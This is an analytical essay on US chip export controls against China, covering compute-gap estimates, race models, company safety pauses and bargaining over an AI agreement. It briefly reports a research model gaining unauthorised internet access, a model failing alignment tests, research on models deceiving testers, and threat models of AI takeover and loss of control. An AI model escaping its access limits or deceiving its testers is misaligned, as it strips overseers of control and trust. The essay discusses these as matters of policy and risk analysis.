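Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has made the most detailed recent comparison of Chinese and American data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined satellite images of a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. AI chips give off a lot of heat, so a building's rooftop cooling units indicate how much electricity its chips can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI work, and three of them showed signs of operating, such as moving fans.

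Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer that the Horinger site probably holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has roughly three-quarters of the computing power of an Nvidia H100, and together the chips match about 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee that is the world's largest.

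The estimate for Horinger is rough, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye thought only two of the other large Chinese sites they reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

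The largest sites matter because training a leading model takes a great many chips at once. Barath Harithas argued in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* that national totals are therefore the wrong measure, and that China only has to concentrate enough compute for one of its companies to match the Americans. He thought China could already equal the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips, and might keep up as they grew to several hundred thousand. Judging by Horinger, China does not seem to have kept up, at least with its own chips in one place. Chinese developers can also spread training over several sites or rent chips abroad, so the size of one campus does not limit what they can train.

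Production figures show the same gap. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia this year. A longer report by Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024, as the main constraint for now. Chinese factories are making more of it, but Nvidia is also getting more out of each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as it could get at home, its output would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

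Export controls are probably responsible for much of this, because China does not lack buildings or electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts its total data-centre capacity at more than 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States. Those totals include ordinary data centres, but China has over two-fifths of America's capacity and a small fraction of its AI chip output, so it is short of chips. Some of the shortage would exist without controls. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* attributes the high share of faulty chips at SMIC partly to immature processes and to the difficulty of making such large chips anywhere. Beijing also withheld approval for a shipment of about 600,000 H200s, according to *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026).

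### Leaks and rented chips

The largest known leak came from a factory. TSMC made about 3 million chip dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). RAND estimated they were equivalent to about 1 million H100s. Estimates of smuggling, which gets the most attention, typically ran to tens of thousands of chips.

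A 910C contains two dies, so three million dies would be more than enough for the roughly 1.5 million 910B and 910C chips that Epoch AI estimates Huawei had sold by March 2026. SMIC made some of those chips, but some of the computing power at Horinger probably comes from dies that TSMC made in Taiwan. Once Huawei has used up the TSMC dies, Chinese factories will have to replace them, and the gap in compute could widen without any new rule.

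Chinese companies also rent AI compute from data centres abroad, which supply about 30 per cent of the compute available to them, according to an estimate cited by Kok and colleagues. They also report a projection by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that this rented compute would grow from the equivalent of 1 million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Combined with the 30 per cent estimate, the 1 million figure implies that Chinese firms have a little over 3 million H100-equivalents in total, about forty times what Horinger holds.

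In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a rule to stop companies from getting round the controls by remote access (BIS, 2026). Data centres abroad now need a licence to provide Chinese clients with large amounts of advanced compute. Tencent's president said that the rule "sets everyone back in China", and Alibaba's chief executive said his company might scale back its data-centre plans. Both companies have reason to exaggerate if they want the rule changed, but two of Nvidia's server partners have also suspended deliveries to South-east Asia. Existing data centres have 90 days to obtain licences, so the full effect will not be visible before February. Enforcement may be hard. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses compute without requiring something like a customer identity check.

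The first step of the argument therefore mostly holds. Chinese developers have much less compute than American ones and would have more if they could buy it freely. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

### Why the lead has shrunk anyway

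Most estimates suggest that the American lead has shrunk since 2022, when it should have grown if less compute for China meant a longer lead. Sihao Huang put Chinese models one and a half to two years behind in mid-2024, and Helen Toner put them about nine months behind in September 2025. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre for AI, found in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models.

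In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3. In a public ranking of chatbots, it finished above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's leading model until June. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the American lead might have collapsed. A month later *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rated China level with the G7 and its partners in AI models, but far behind in chips. In October researchers at DeepSeek estimated that the gap was about three to six months, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), which summarises an article in The Information.

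These estimates measure different things. CAISI used a suite of tests, while a ranking based on users' preferences favors answers that people enjoy reading. Comparisons of released models also leave out any models American companies are holding back, so the real lead may be longer. But the estimates would have to be far off for the lead to be growing rather than shrinking.

There are several ways to reconcile a large gap in compute with a small gap between models, and they have different implications for policy.

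Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and Parekh reports that these chips were vital to training Kimi K3. If so, the model is evidence of what Chinese engineers can do with American chips, and the November rule might slow its successors. Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal for newer Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

Chinese companies have also used distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one to acquire some of its abilities without repeating all the work that produced them. Anthropic and OpenAI began policing this much more aggressively in September. DeepSeek's researchers thought the gap could widen to nine months if the American companies stopped distillation completely. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists export controls and the crackdown on distillation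 as reasons Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. But DeepSeek's estimate was about distillation, which companies can restrict without any chip rule.

Finally, chip shortages may have made Chinese developers more efficient. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that after the 2022 controls Chinese researchers put relatively more effort into compressing models and running them efficiently. Around major American policy announcements, Chinese developers also made many more copies of open-source AI projects to work on, while the number made by American developers hardly changed. These changes coincided with the controls, but the study cannot prove that the controls caused them. If they did, American companies got some of the benefit, since they can also read the research and use the open models.

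Chinese developers have made less progress in replacing Western chips with domestic ones. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a very large model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* sets out to check. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

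Judging the controls requires comparing the United States' present lead with the lead it would have had without them, which nobody can observe. Even if the lead is shrinking, the controls have been useful if China would otherwise have caught up or moved ahead. The evidence on chips makes it likely that the controls have lengthened the lead, probably by months, but gives little support to Amodei's hope of one or two years.

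The controls could also shorten the time available in a way that this comparison misses. As long as advanced chips remain scarce, some of those that Nvidia cannot sell to China go to American companies. This probably speeds up American AI a little, contrary to what some supporters of the controls on the EA Forum assumed.

### Alexander's estimates and Krishnan's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander has tried to weigh the benefit of the controls against the burden of safety rules. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he estimated that the United States had ten times as much compute as China, which he equated with a lead of one to two years. For 2026, he used the Institute for Progress's projections of how much compute each country would add.

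| Policy | New American compute for each unit of new Chinese compute |
|---|---|
| Controls, with no smuggling | 31 |
| Controls, with smuggling at the usual rate | 10 |
| Advanced chips sold to China | about 2 |

Events have not matched the projection in the last row, because Nvidia stopped shipping the H200s that Trump had approved and Beijing discouraged companies from buying them. If the projections count only chips inside each country, they also overstate the American advantage, since Chinese companies rent so much computing power abroad. Alexander's conversion from compute to time seems to overstate the American lead too. It implies that with a tenfold advantage the United States should be one to two years ahead, but the estimates from 2026 are all below nine months.

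Alexander compared these figures with the cost of the safety laws under debate in 2025, which would require large developers to publish safety plans and test for dangerous abilities. He put the direct cost of testing at about $25 million, a thousandth of the cost of a $25 billion training run. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would raise the total to about 1 per cent. He allowed another 1 per cent for the next round of laws and concluded that America's tenfold advantage would fall to 9.8. Selling advanced chips to China would reduce the lead far more.

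Rohit Krishnan, another blogger, accepted most of this, including the case for chip controls, but disputed the 1 per cent figure. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he compared safety rules to Facebook's legal department. The department's roughly 2,000 lawyers and staff are 2.5 per cent of the workforce, but he thought they slow the company down by far more, because other people have to wait for them. He also doubted Alexander's assumption that China is content to follow a year or two behind. The founder of DeepSeek has said he believes in superintelligence, and Beijing can redirect money quickly when it sees an opportunity.

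Krishnan mainly argued that the answer depends on which future one expects. He listed five uncertainties, including how fast AI will improve and how hard it will be to control. If AI soon begins to improve itself and China is close behind, every month matters, and a rule that slows American companies could be disastrous. If progress is gradual and the compute advantage lasts, six months of delay might do no harm. A reader replied that the first country to reach self-improving AI would not necessarily win, because a rival that starts a few months later might improve faster.

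Krishnan is probably right that staff numbers and testing budgets understate the burden of rules, but the laws that Alexander discussed would still use very little of the lead. By his conversion, 2 per cent of compute is worth three to six days, so these laws are not the kind of slowdown Amodei and Aschenbrenner had in mind. A three-month pause, by contrast, would use at least half of a lead of three to six months.

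### Why a close race can be the most dangerous

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. More safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

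A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the team in second place can expect 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from letting it win. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety level to just under 0.2, and would then expect just under 0.2. It has nothing to gain by overtaking. If the leader were more careful, with a safety level of 0.6, the second team could expect 0.3 from losing and almost 0.4 from overtaking, so it would cut corners and win. The leader can therefore afford a safety level no higher than its lead divided by enmity:

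*s* = lead ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

In this example, the leader's best protection against being overtaken leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader doubles its lead to 0.4, it can raise its safety level to 0.8, and the chance falls to 20 per cent. This is the mathematical case for export controls. But halving enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 has the same effect, and if a policy doubles both the lead and enmity, the chance of disaster stays at 60 per cent.

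Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that more teams and greater enmity between them can raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Information can raise it too, because teams that do not know how they compare tend to be more careful than teams that know a rival is just behind them. China specialists supply this kind of information when they measure Chinese models. Their measurements could do harm if they show that the lead is short, but could help if it is long, since the leader would have less need to rush.

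*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models races between states. As Hatz explains in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the model combines ideas from the study of nuclear arms races and patent races. It takes the dilemma of a state that gains power from a technology that could also cause a catastrophe from the arms race research, and adds the uncertainty about who will succeed and the advantage of being first from the patent race research.

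They too found closely matched competitors particularly dangerous. A state far ahead gains little by cutting corners, because it will probably win anyway, and a state far behind may lose even if it cuts them all. When two states are close, each can change the result by taking a risk, and each knows the other can too.

Their other main finding is that investment in safety can increase the danger by encouraging states to deploy a system earlier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new military AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if an army deploys it now and a 4 per cent chance if the army waits a year. Deploying now adds six percentage points of risk, and the army will accept at most four to be first, so it waits. Then researchers halve both risks, to 5 and 2 per cent. Deploying now adds only three points, so the army goes ahead, and the risk it takes rises from 4 per cent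 to 5.

These models support part of the argument for controls. Chinese AI systems are perhaps three to six months behind, so the race is close and a few more months could matter a good deal. But each model assumes that the leader wants to avoid disaster and will use a longer lead to be more cautious. That is the third step of the argument, and testing it requires evidence of how companies behave.

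### What companies have done with their lead

The best recent evidence comes from OpenAI, which slowed down several times in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). From September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

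OpenAI gave up time and a product launch, and it says its stricter requirements are still slowing releases. This is evidence against the view that competition makes caution impossible. But the two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and one covered only part of the company's training. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so customers waited weeks for a new model. OpenAI made each decision after finding a problem, whereas Amodei and Aschenbrenner wanted developers to stop for longer, before a system became too capable to control.

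It is also unclear whether the lead over China made the pauses possible. OpenAI might have paused after a model reached the internet even if DeepSeek had been only a week behind, because a worse incident could have led to lawsuits or new laws. Before crediting the lead, we would want evidence that OpenAI considered how far behind China was when it decided how long to pause.

OpenAI's closest competitors are American. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it second, behind a model that Anthropic had released about a week earlier. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, the leader's distance from its nearest rival limits how cautious it can be, wherever that rival is. If OpenAI is a week from Anthropic and six months from DeepSeek, export controls can lengthen the six-month gap, but the one-week gap still limits caution. Huang had made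 a similar point about Google DeepMind.

Supporters of controls have a good answer to this. The US government can make all American companies slow down together, by law or by taking over the work as Aschenbrenner expected, but it cannot order Chinese companies to do so. How long such a pause could last would depend on how far American companies were ahead of Chinese ones. On this view, controls keep a pause possible for a government that may want one later.

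The current US government shows little sign of wanting to give up some of its lead over China to make AI safer. Trump has instead treated the lead as a reason to avoid new guardrails. A future president could decide differently, perhaps after an accident. But officials who have defended the controls for years as a way to win may find it hard to explain why the country should give up part of its lead.

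A pause by American companies might shrink their lead by less than the length of the pause. To the extent that Chinese companies progress by distilling American models, they have less to learn from when American companies stop releasing new ones. A six-month pause might then bring China only two or three months closer. This assumes that Chinese developers are mainly followers, which Krishnan doubted. The argument would also fail if American companies had already blocked distillation, because Chinese companies would by then have learned to manage without it.

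The fourth step, from slowing down to lower risk, depends on what people do with the time. Researchers who are close to understanding why a model deceives its testers could use an extra three months well. Three months would make little difference if controlling advanced AI turns out to be easy, or if it takes a decade of research. A company can also pause training but keep buying chips, then make a larger jump when it resumes.

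### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that export controls add 6 months to the American lead, and that the chance of a catastrophe after *t* months of extra safety work is

risk = 0.20 × e^(−0.1*t*).

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. In the formula, the risk starts at 20 per cent, and each month of work removes nearly a tenth of the remaining risk.

If developers spend a quarter of the added time on safety, *t* is 1.5 and the risk falls to 17.2 per cent. If they spend all 6 months on safety, the risk falls to 11.0 per cent. If they spend none, the risk stays at 20 per cent, however much time the controls add.

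| Added months spent on safety | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% |
| 1.5 | 17.2% |
| 6 | 11.0% |

If developers spend a quarter of the added lead on safety, doubling that lead to 12 months would reduce the risk to 14.8 per cent. Keeping the lead at 6 months and persuading developers to spend half of it on safety would have the same effect, since either change gives researchers 3 months. The choice between them therefore depends on which is easier to achieve. Safety-motivated analysts in Washington have put much more visible effort into lengthening the lead than into getting developers to commit to using it for safety.

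The controls might also raise the starting risk, for example by making China hurry or by making an agreement on safety harder to reach. If developers spend a quarter of the added time on safety, the controls do more harm than good once the starting risk rises from 20 per cent to above 23.2 per cent. If they spend all of it on safety, that threshold is 36.4 per cent.

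## Do controls give bargaining leverage or make agreement harder?

Export controls could also lower catastrophic risk if they helped bring about an agreement for both countries to slow down. Many supporters think they would. They argue that China will accept limits on its AI only if it gains something by agreeing or loses something by refusing, and that access to chips is the most valuable thing Washington can offer or withhold. Opponents think controls make agreement harder because they convince Beijing that the United States wants to hold China back, weaken the Chinese experts who argue for working with foreigners on safety, and widen a lead that Washington would have to give up in any equal deal.

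### Leverage and trust

On the EA Forum, Aleš Ziegler asked whether the Trump administration's easing of the chip controls might be good for humanity. He said he was not at all confident, but he thought the usual arguments against easing made no sense. He reasoned that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might be close, the world would need an international pause, and hostile acts in the field of AI would make one harder to arrange.

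A participant called Peter, who said he works on export-control policy, replied that China would agree to a joint pause only if the alternative were a race it was losing. If Washington first gave China equal access to compute, he argued, China would be well placed to race and would have no reason to stop. He said countries give up weapons as part of an arms-control treaty, not before it. He also thought the controls had already damaged relations with Beijing, and that relaxing a rule would not make Beijing forgive the past four years. Easing the controls would therefore give away the US advantage without regaining goodwill.

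Ziegler accepted that controls would be sensible leverage for a government seeking a mutual pause. But Biden was not seeking one when he imposed them, and Trump wanted one even less. A deal also needs trust, and Ziegler thought trust was scarce, while the United States already had plenty of leverage through its general power. He also thought that lifting a hostile measure restores some, but not all, of the trust lost by imposing it. Similarly, share prices fell when Trump announced his tariffs in April 2025 and partly recovered when he reversed some of them, even though investors had learned how unpredictable he was.

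The comparison with investors is not very convincing, because a shareholder can sell quickly, while a government planning its chip supply for the next decade has to prepare for US policy to change again. Chinese officials saw Washington ban sales of the H20 chip and then allow them again within months, and they may have concluded that any relief is temporary. That supports Peter's view that easing the controls earns little trust.

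It also weakens his case for leverage. The controls give Chinese officials a reason to agree only if they believe that agreeing would get the controls lifted. No American administration is known to have named a step on AI safety that would do that.

Ziegler suggested a policy that would address this difficulty. Washington would first offer China an international framework and state that it would impose controls if China refused, as it had tied sanctions on Russia to the invasion of Ukraine. It would try to win the race only if China refused. Another participant, Erich Grunewald, objected that a president might have this option, but an individual analyst has little control over which strategy the government adopts and has to favour or oppose chip controls without knowing which strategy they will serve.

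Ziegler also argued that the bigger the American lead in AI, the harder a president would find it to agree to a pause. He doubted that China would accept a permanently inferior position, so a pause would have to set the same ceiling for both countries. The United States would then have to wait while China caught up, or scale back what it already had, and a bigger lead would mean giving up more. He wondered whether this was why the superpowers limited their nuclear arsenals only after the Soviet Union had more or less caught up.

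The history of nuclear arms control supports a narrower claim, that a large lead may be an obstacle to an equal ceiling on AI but not to incident reporting or shared testing methods. Those measures require the leader to give up much less. The first treaty to limit nuclear missiles dates from 1972, when the American and Soviet arsenals were roughly comparable. But in 1963, when the United States was far ahead, the two countries had already agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, which left the American advantage in place.

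### Plans A to D

Grunewald and Ziegler traced much of their disagreement to different expectations about the future. They used the labels Plans A to D, from an article by Ryan Greenblatt, for ways the world might approach very powerful AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, identifies Greenblatt as chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed forecasts of AI development, uses the same letters. Nick Marsh describes its version in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the group.

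| Plan | What happens, in Marsh's version | What export controls could do |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China agree to slow down, and each can check that the other is complying | Help or hurt, depending on how they affect each side's willingness to agree |
| B | There is no strong agreement. The US government builds a lead of at least a year, sabotages projects that will not cooperate, and spends the lead on safety research | Lengthen the lead on which the plan depends |
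| C | Companies race with little government involvement, but one or more of the leaders are somewhat worried and try to buy time for safety | Help if a Chinese rival is what prevents the leader from slowing down |
| D | Companies race, the leader is not worried, and a handful of its employees work on the danger | Little, because the leader would not use extra time for safety |

Grunewald thought Plans B and C were much more likely than Plan A, that controls would be very useful in both, and that easing them unilaterally would hardly change the chance of Plan A. Ziegler did not think Plan A was that much less likely, and he feared controls would spoil future negotiations over it. He agreed that controls help in Plan B but could not see how they help in Plan C, because he expects superintelligence built in the next few decades to go badly whichever country builds it. Grunewald thought American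 systems would probably be safer and would reflect better values.

Two people can therefore agree about how Beijing will react to a chip ban and still disagree about whether the ban is a good idea. One may expect the US government to take charge and use its lead carefully, while the other expects the government to do nothing, or doubts that the developer's nationality matters.

Marsh considers Plan A much safer than Plan B, and Plan B safer than the other two, although he thinks Plan A is the least likely. He reports that people at the AI Futures Project disagree about export controls, and he has little confidence in policies of this kind. A deal needs both governments to be willing, but anything that improves America's prospects in a race worsens China's, which makes China keener to settle and the United States less keen. Controls may therefore help if the United States wants a deal and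 China is stalling, but they make a deal less likely if China wants one and the United States does not.

The two presidents' public statements fit the second case better. Xi has called for coordination on AI, while Trump has opposed global rules that might constrain it. But public statements are a poor guide to what Beijing would accept, since a country that is behind loses little by calling for limits on the country ahead of it.

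In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario that it recommends as a goal and does not present as a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In a LessWrong discussion, *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of the scenario's writers conceded that the argument that China would want a deal becomes much weaker if China catches up or does not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, though the United States would then have more reason to want one. The present situation is close to this, with Chinese models perhaps three to six months behind. Supporters of controls can reply that this is why the gap has to grow, but by the same reasoning a wider gap would reduce Washington's interest in a deal.

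Controls may also affect whether the two sides could verify a deal. Marsh warns that delay makes verification harder, because there are more chips in the world every year and China makes more of its own. American officials can ask to see Nvidia's and TSMC's sales records, but Huawei and SMIC do not have to show them anything. If a ban on American chips speeds up Chinese production, more of China's compute will come from chips whose sales those officials cannot check.

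His own proposals are meant to avoid the dispute over controls. He would begin with a small agreement in which the United States and China are open about AI progress and verify each other's large data centres. The United States would build a registry of AI chips, starting with its own intelligence on where they are. It would also develop equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones, so that companies could keep earning money from their chips during a pause.

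### The payoffs of racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) ask whether racing is in a country's own interest. As they reconstruct it, the case for racing assumes that (1) developers can build AGI soon, (2) whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage (enough superiority to dominate every other country), (3) a nation's security depends on who gains that advantage, and (4) some other country is already racing or will. They first accept all four assumptions to show that racing looks bad even to someone who believes them, and later question the second and fourth.

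They define racing as acting mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. A racing country avoids slowing itself down and tries to slow its competitors. Chip controls can serve the second aim, but a government that restricted Chinese compute while also holding back its own companies would not be racing in this sense.

They present the argument as a series of payoff tables for two countries. Across the tables, one country's payoffs change as follows.

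| | The case for racing | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting that the winner can dominate | After adding the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column of numbers shows the prisoner's dilemma that Sihao Huang described. Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 instead of the 3 they would each get if neither raced.

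Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the payoff of a mutual race, because they think supporters of racing underrate its danger. They list five possible catastrophes: AI with harmful goals taking over, someone using obedient AI to seize power, a war to stop a rival from getting AGI, a series of shocks that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of control to machines. Technical research on making AI obey its developers directly addresses only the first. The others also require laws, treaties and institutions, which take time. Racing also makes some technical research less useful. A test that reveals a dangerous model does little good if competition keeps the developer from stopping. And if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models.

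A country gains less from racing alone if being first isn't enough to dominate its rivals, and it may not be. The winner might need to be many generations ahead, and a rival can steal its models, copy some of their abilities through distillation, or sabotage its data centres. If AI systems began to improve themselves very quickly, the leading country might get far ahead and lose control of them.

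Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation would reduce the dangers of AI and might ease tensions. Game theorists call the resulting game a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but each can catch only a hare alone, so each should hunt the stag only if the other will too. Likewise, each country now does best by matching its rival, whether that means holding back or racing.

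Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the numbers matters, but the order shows how much depends on that final change. In the third column of numbers, racing still never does worse than holding back. Both score 3 if the rival holds back, while racing scores 1 and holding back scores 0 if the rival races. Doubts about victory and fear of catastrophe do not get the two countries out of the trap. The countries need cooperation that works, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not estimate how likely that is. Nor do they take a position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race. They argue that such certainty is unrealistic, and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race.

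The paper does not evaluate export controls, but the final column can show how both claims about them might be true. If we treat the numbers as real and let *p* be China's estimate of the probability that the United States will hold back, China expects 5*p* from holding back and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so it should hold back if *p* is above one third.

If controls halve everything China can expect from racing, the threshold falls from one third to one eighth, and China is much easier to persuade, as Peter argued. But if the controls also make Beijing so suspicious that its estimate of *p* falls from 40 per cent to 10, that estimate is below even the new threshold, and China races when it would have held back without the controls.

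The controls would also change American calculations. If they add one point to America's payoff whenever it races, the United States should hold back only if it sees at least a two-thirds chance that China will too, up from one-third without controls.

Controls could also help enforce an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think countries would need ways to punish anyone who broke the rules, and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. The threat of a chip ban could be one such punishment, but only against a country that can still buy chips. Flynn's 2020 proposal to restrict equipment first and keep selling chips would have preserved that threat. Washington used it up with the October 2022 rule, but can restore it by allowing sales, as it began to do in 2025.

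### Negotiating from strength

In October 2026 the two philosophers returned to the subject with the political scientist Matthew Rendall. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers for a country that races: it may lose, it may set off a war, and everyone may lose control of the systems the race produces.

They criticise Aschenbrenner's hope that the United States could get well ahead and then negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength. The plan seems to assume that America would reach superintelligence before China started a preventive war. Washington would then have to frighten Beijing into accepting its terms, or disarm it with bearable losses. The American government would also have to care about safety when nobody could force it to, and its monopoly would have to not help a dictator to power at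 home.

These objections are strong against leverage that comes from near-total dominance, but weaker against a more modest bargain, such as selling China a fixed number of chips in return for access to its largest data centres. That bargain would not require superintelligence or a threat to overthrow anyone, and either side could withdraw from it.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the race has started. They see little sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they think Washington has not raced consistently either, because it has repeatedly loosened chip controls. But *Against racing to AGI* defines a racing country as one that both slows its rivals and refuses to slow itself. Washington has relaxed some of its efforts to slow China, but Trump has also resisted guardrails at home. Selling chips for a share of the revenue may reflect an interest in money more than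 in restraint.

Some of their evidence is also weakening. They see less secrecy and fewer technology controls in AI than there were in the nuclear arms race, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models, and China has since proposed restrictions of its own.

Their most practical proposal needs no leverage. Either government could publish what it learns about controlling AI without first settling the dispute over chips, because neither gains if the other loses control of its AI. The same was true of nuclear weapons during the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the weapons' unauthorised use.

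### How China has responded

If controls mainly antagonise Beijing, we would expect China to retaliate and refuse to talk. It has retaliated. On December 3, 2024, a day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in electronics and weapons. By May 2025 the retaliation also covered rare earths, Paul Triolo notes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He expected production stoppages at electric car makers and said Western countries would have to rebuild whole supply chains.

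Washington then retaliated. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes how the Trump administration restricted exports of chip-design software and ethane, a raw material for plastics with no clear connection to national security. The administration also suspended licences it had already issued for machine tools and aviation equipment. CSIS concludes that both sides were using export controls merely as bargaining chips rather than for their proper purpose.

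China's retaliation matters for the leverage argument mainly because it showed that China had a chokepoint too. An American official who threatens to withhold chips now has to expect a Chinese threat to withhold minerals. Washington then has to use some of its leverage to get the minerals back, as it did in the summer of 2025, when it lifted the software ban in return for rare earths. However, Beijing was responding to tariffs as well as export controls.

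China's latest measure is harder to interpret. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

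Beijing could have copied the American system in this draft to give itself something to withhold. The draft gives China little leverage for now, because many foreigners use the open models that it exempts. But the commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, which is also a purpose of the talks with Washington. A government that wanted to keep dangerous models from terrorists would need rules like these. The draft appeared three weeks after the two countries agreed on an incident channel, and it did not stop the Shenzhen summit in November.

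China has generally not refused to talk about AI because of the controls. Its officials met American officials in Geneva seven months after Washington tightened the chip rules in October 2023. In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan with "Winning the Race" in its title, three days before a world AI conference opened in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang responded at the conference by proposing a global organisation for cooperation on AI, an offer made to the rest of the world and not specifically to Washington. He may have been sincere, or he may have seen a chance to win over countries that disliked the American plan.

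The controls did not silence Chinese advocates of AI safety either. Their AI safety association opened in February 2025, more than two years after the chip ban and about a month after the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule. The rivalry may even have strengthened their argument that China needed a body to represent it abroad. But nobody can say whether the association's founders would have obtained a stronger body if relations had been friendlier.

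The Cairo Review article made a stronger claim, that American policy had blocked an international safety regime and would continue to do so. The September 2026 agreement counts only partly against that claim, since a channel between two governments is much less than a regime. Triolo also warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan, when it otherwise would not have, if it came to believe that American companies were close to AGI and were using chips made there. The talks have not removed that danger.

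### Why the talks of 2026 do not settle the question

Official talks on AI made their clearest progress in 2026, after Trump had approved sales of the H200. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), by April the president had relaxed controls on some advanced chips, with a 25 per cent tariff on the H200, while Congress was trying to tighten them. The agreements to hold a dialogue and set up an incident channel followed in May and September.

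An opponent of controls could say that Washington became less hostile and Beijing more willing to talk. A supporter could say that the controls gave Trump something to offer, and that the offer worked. Both accounts, and several others, fit the order of events.

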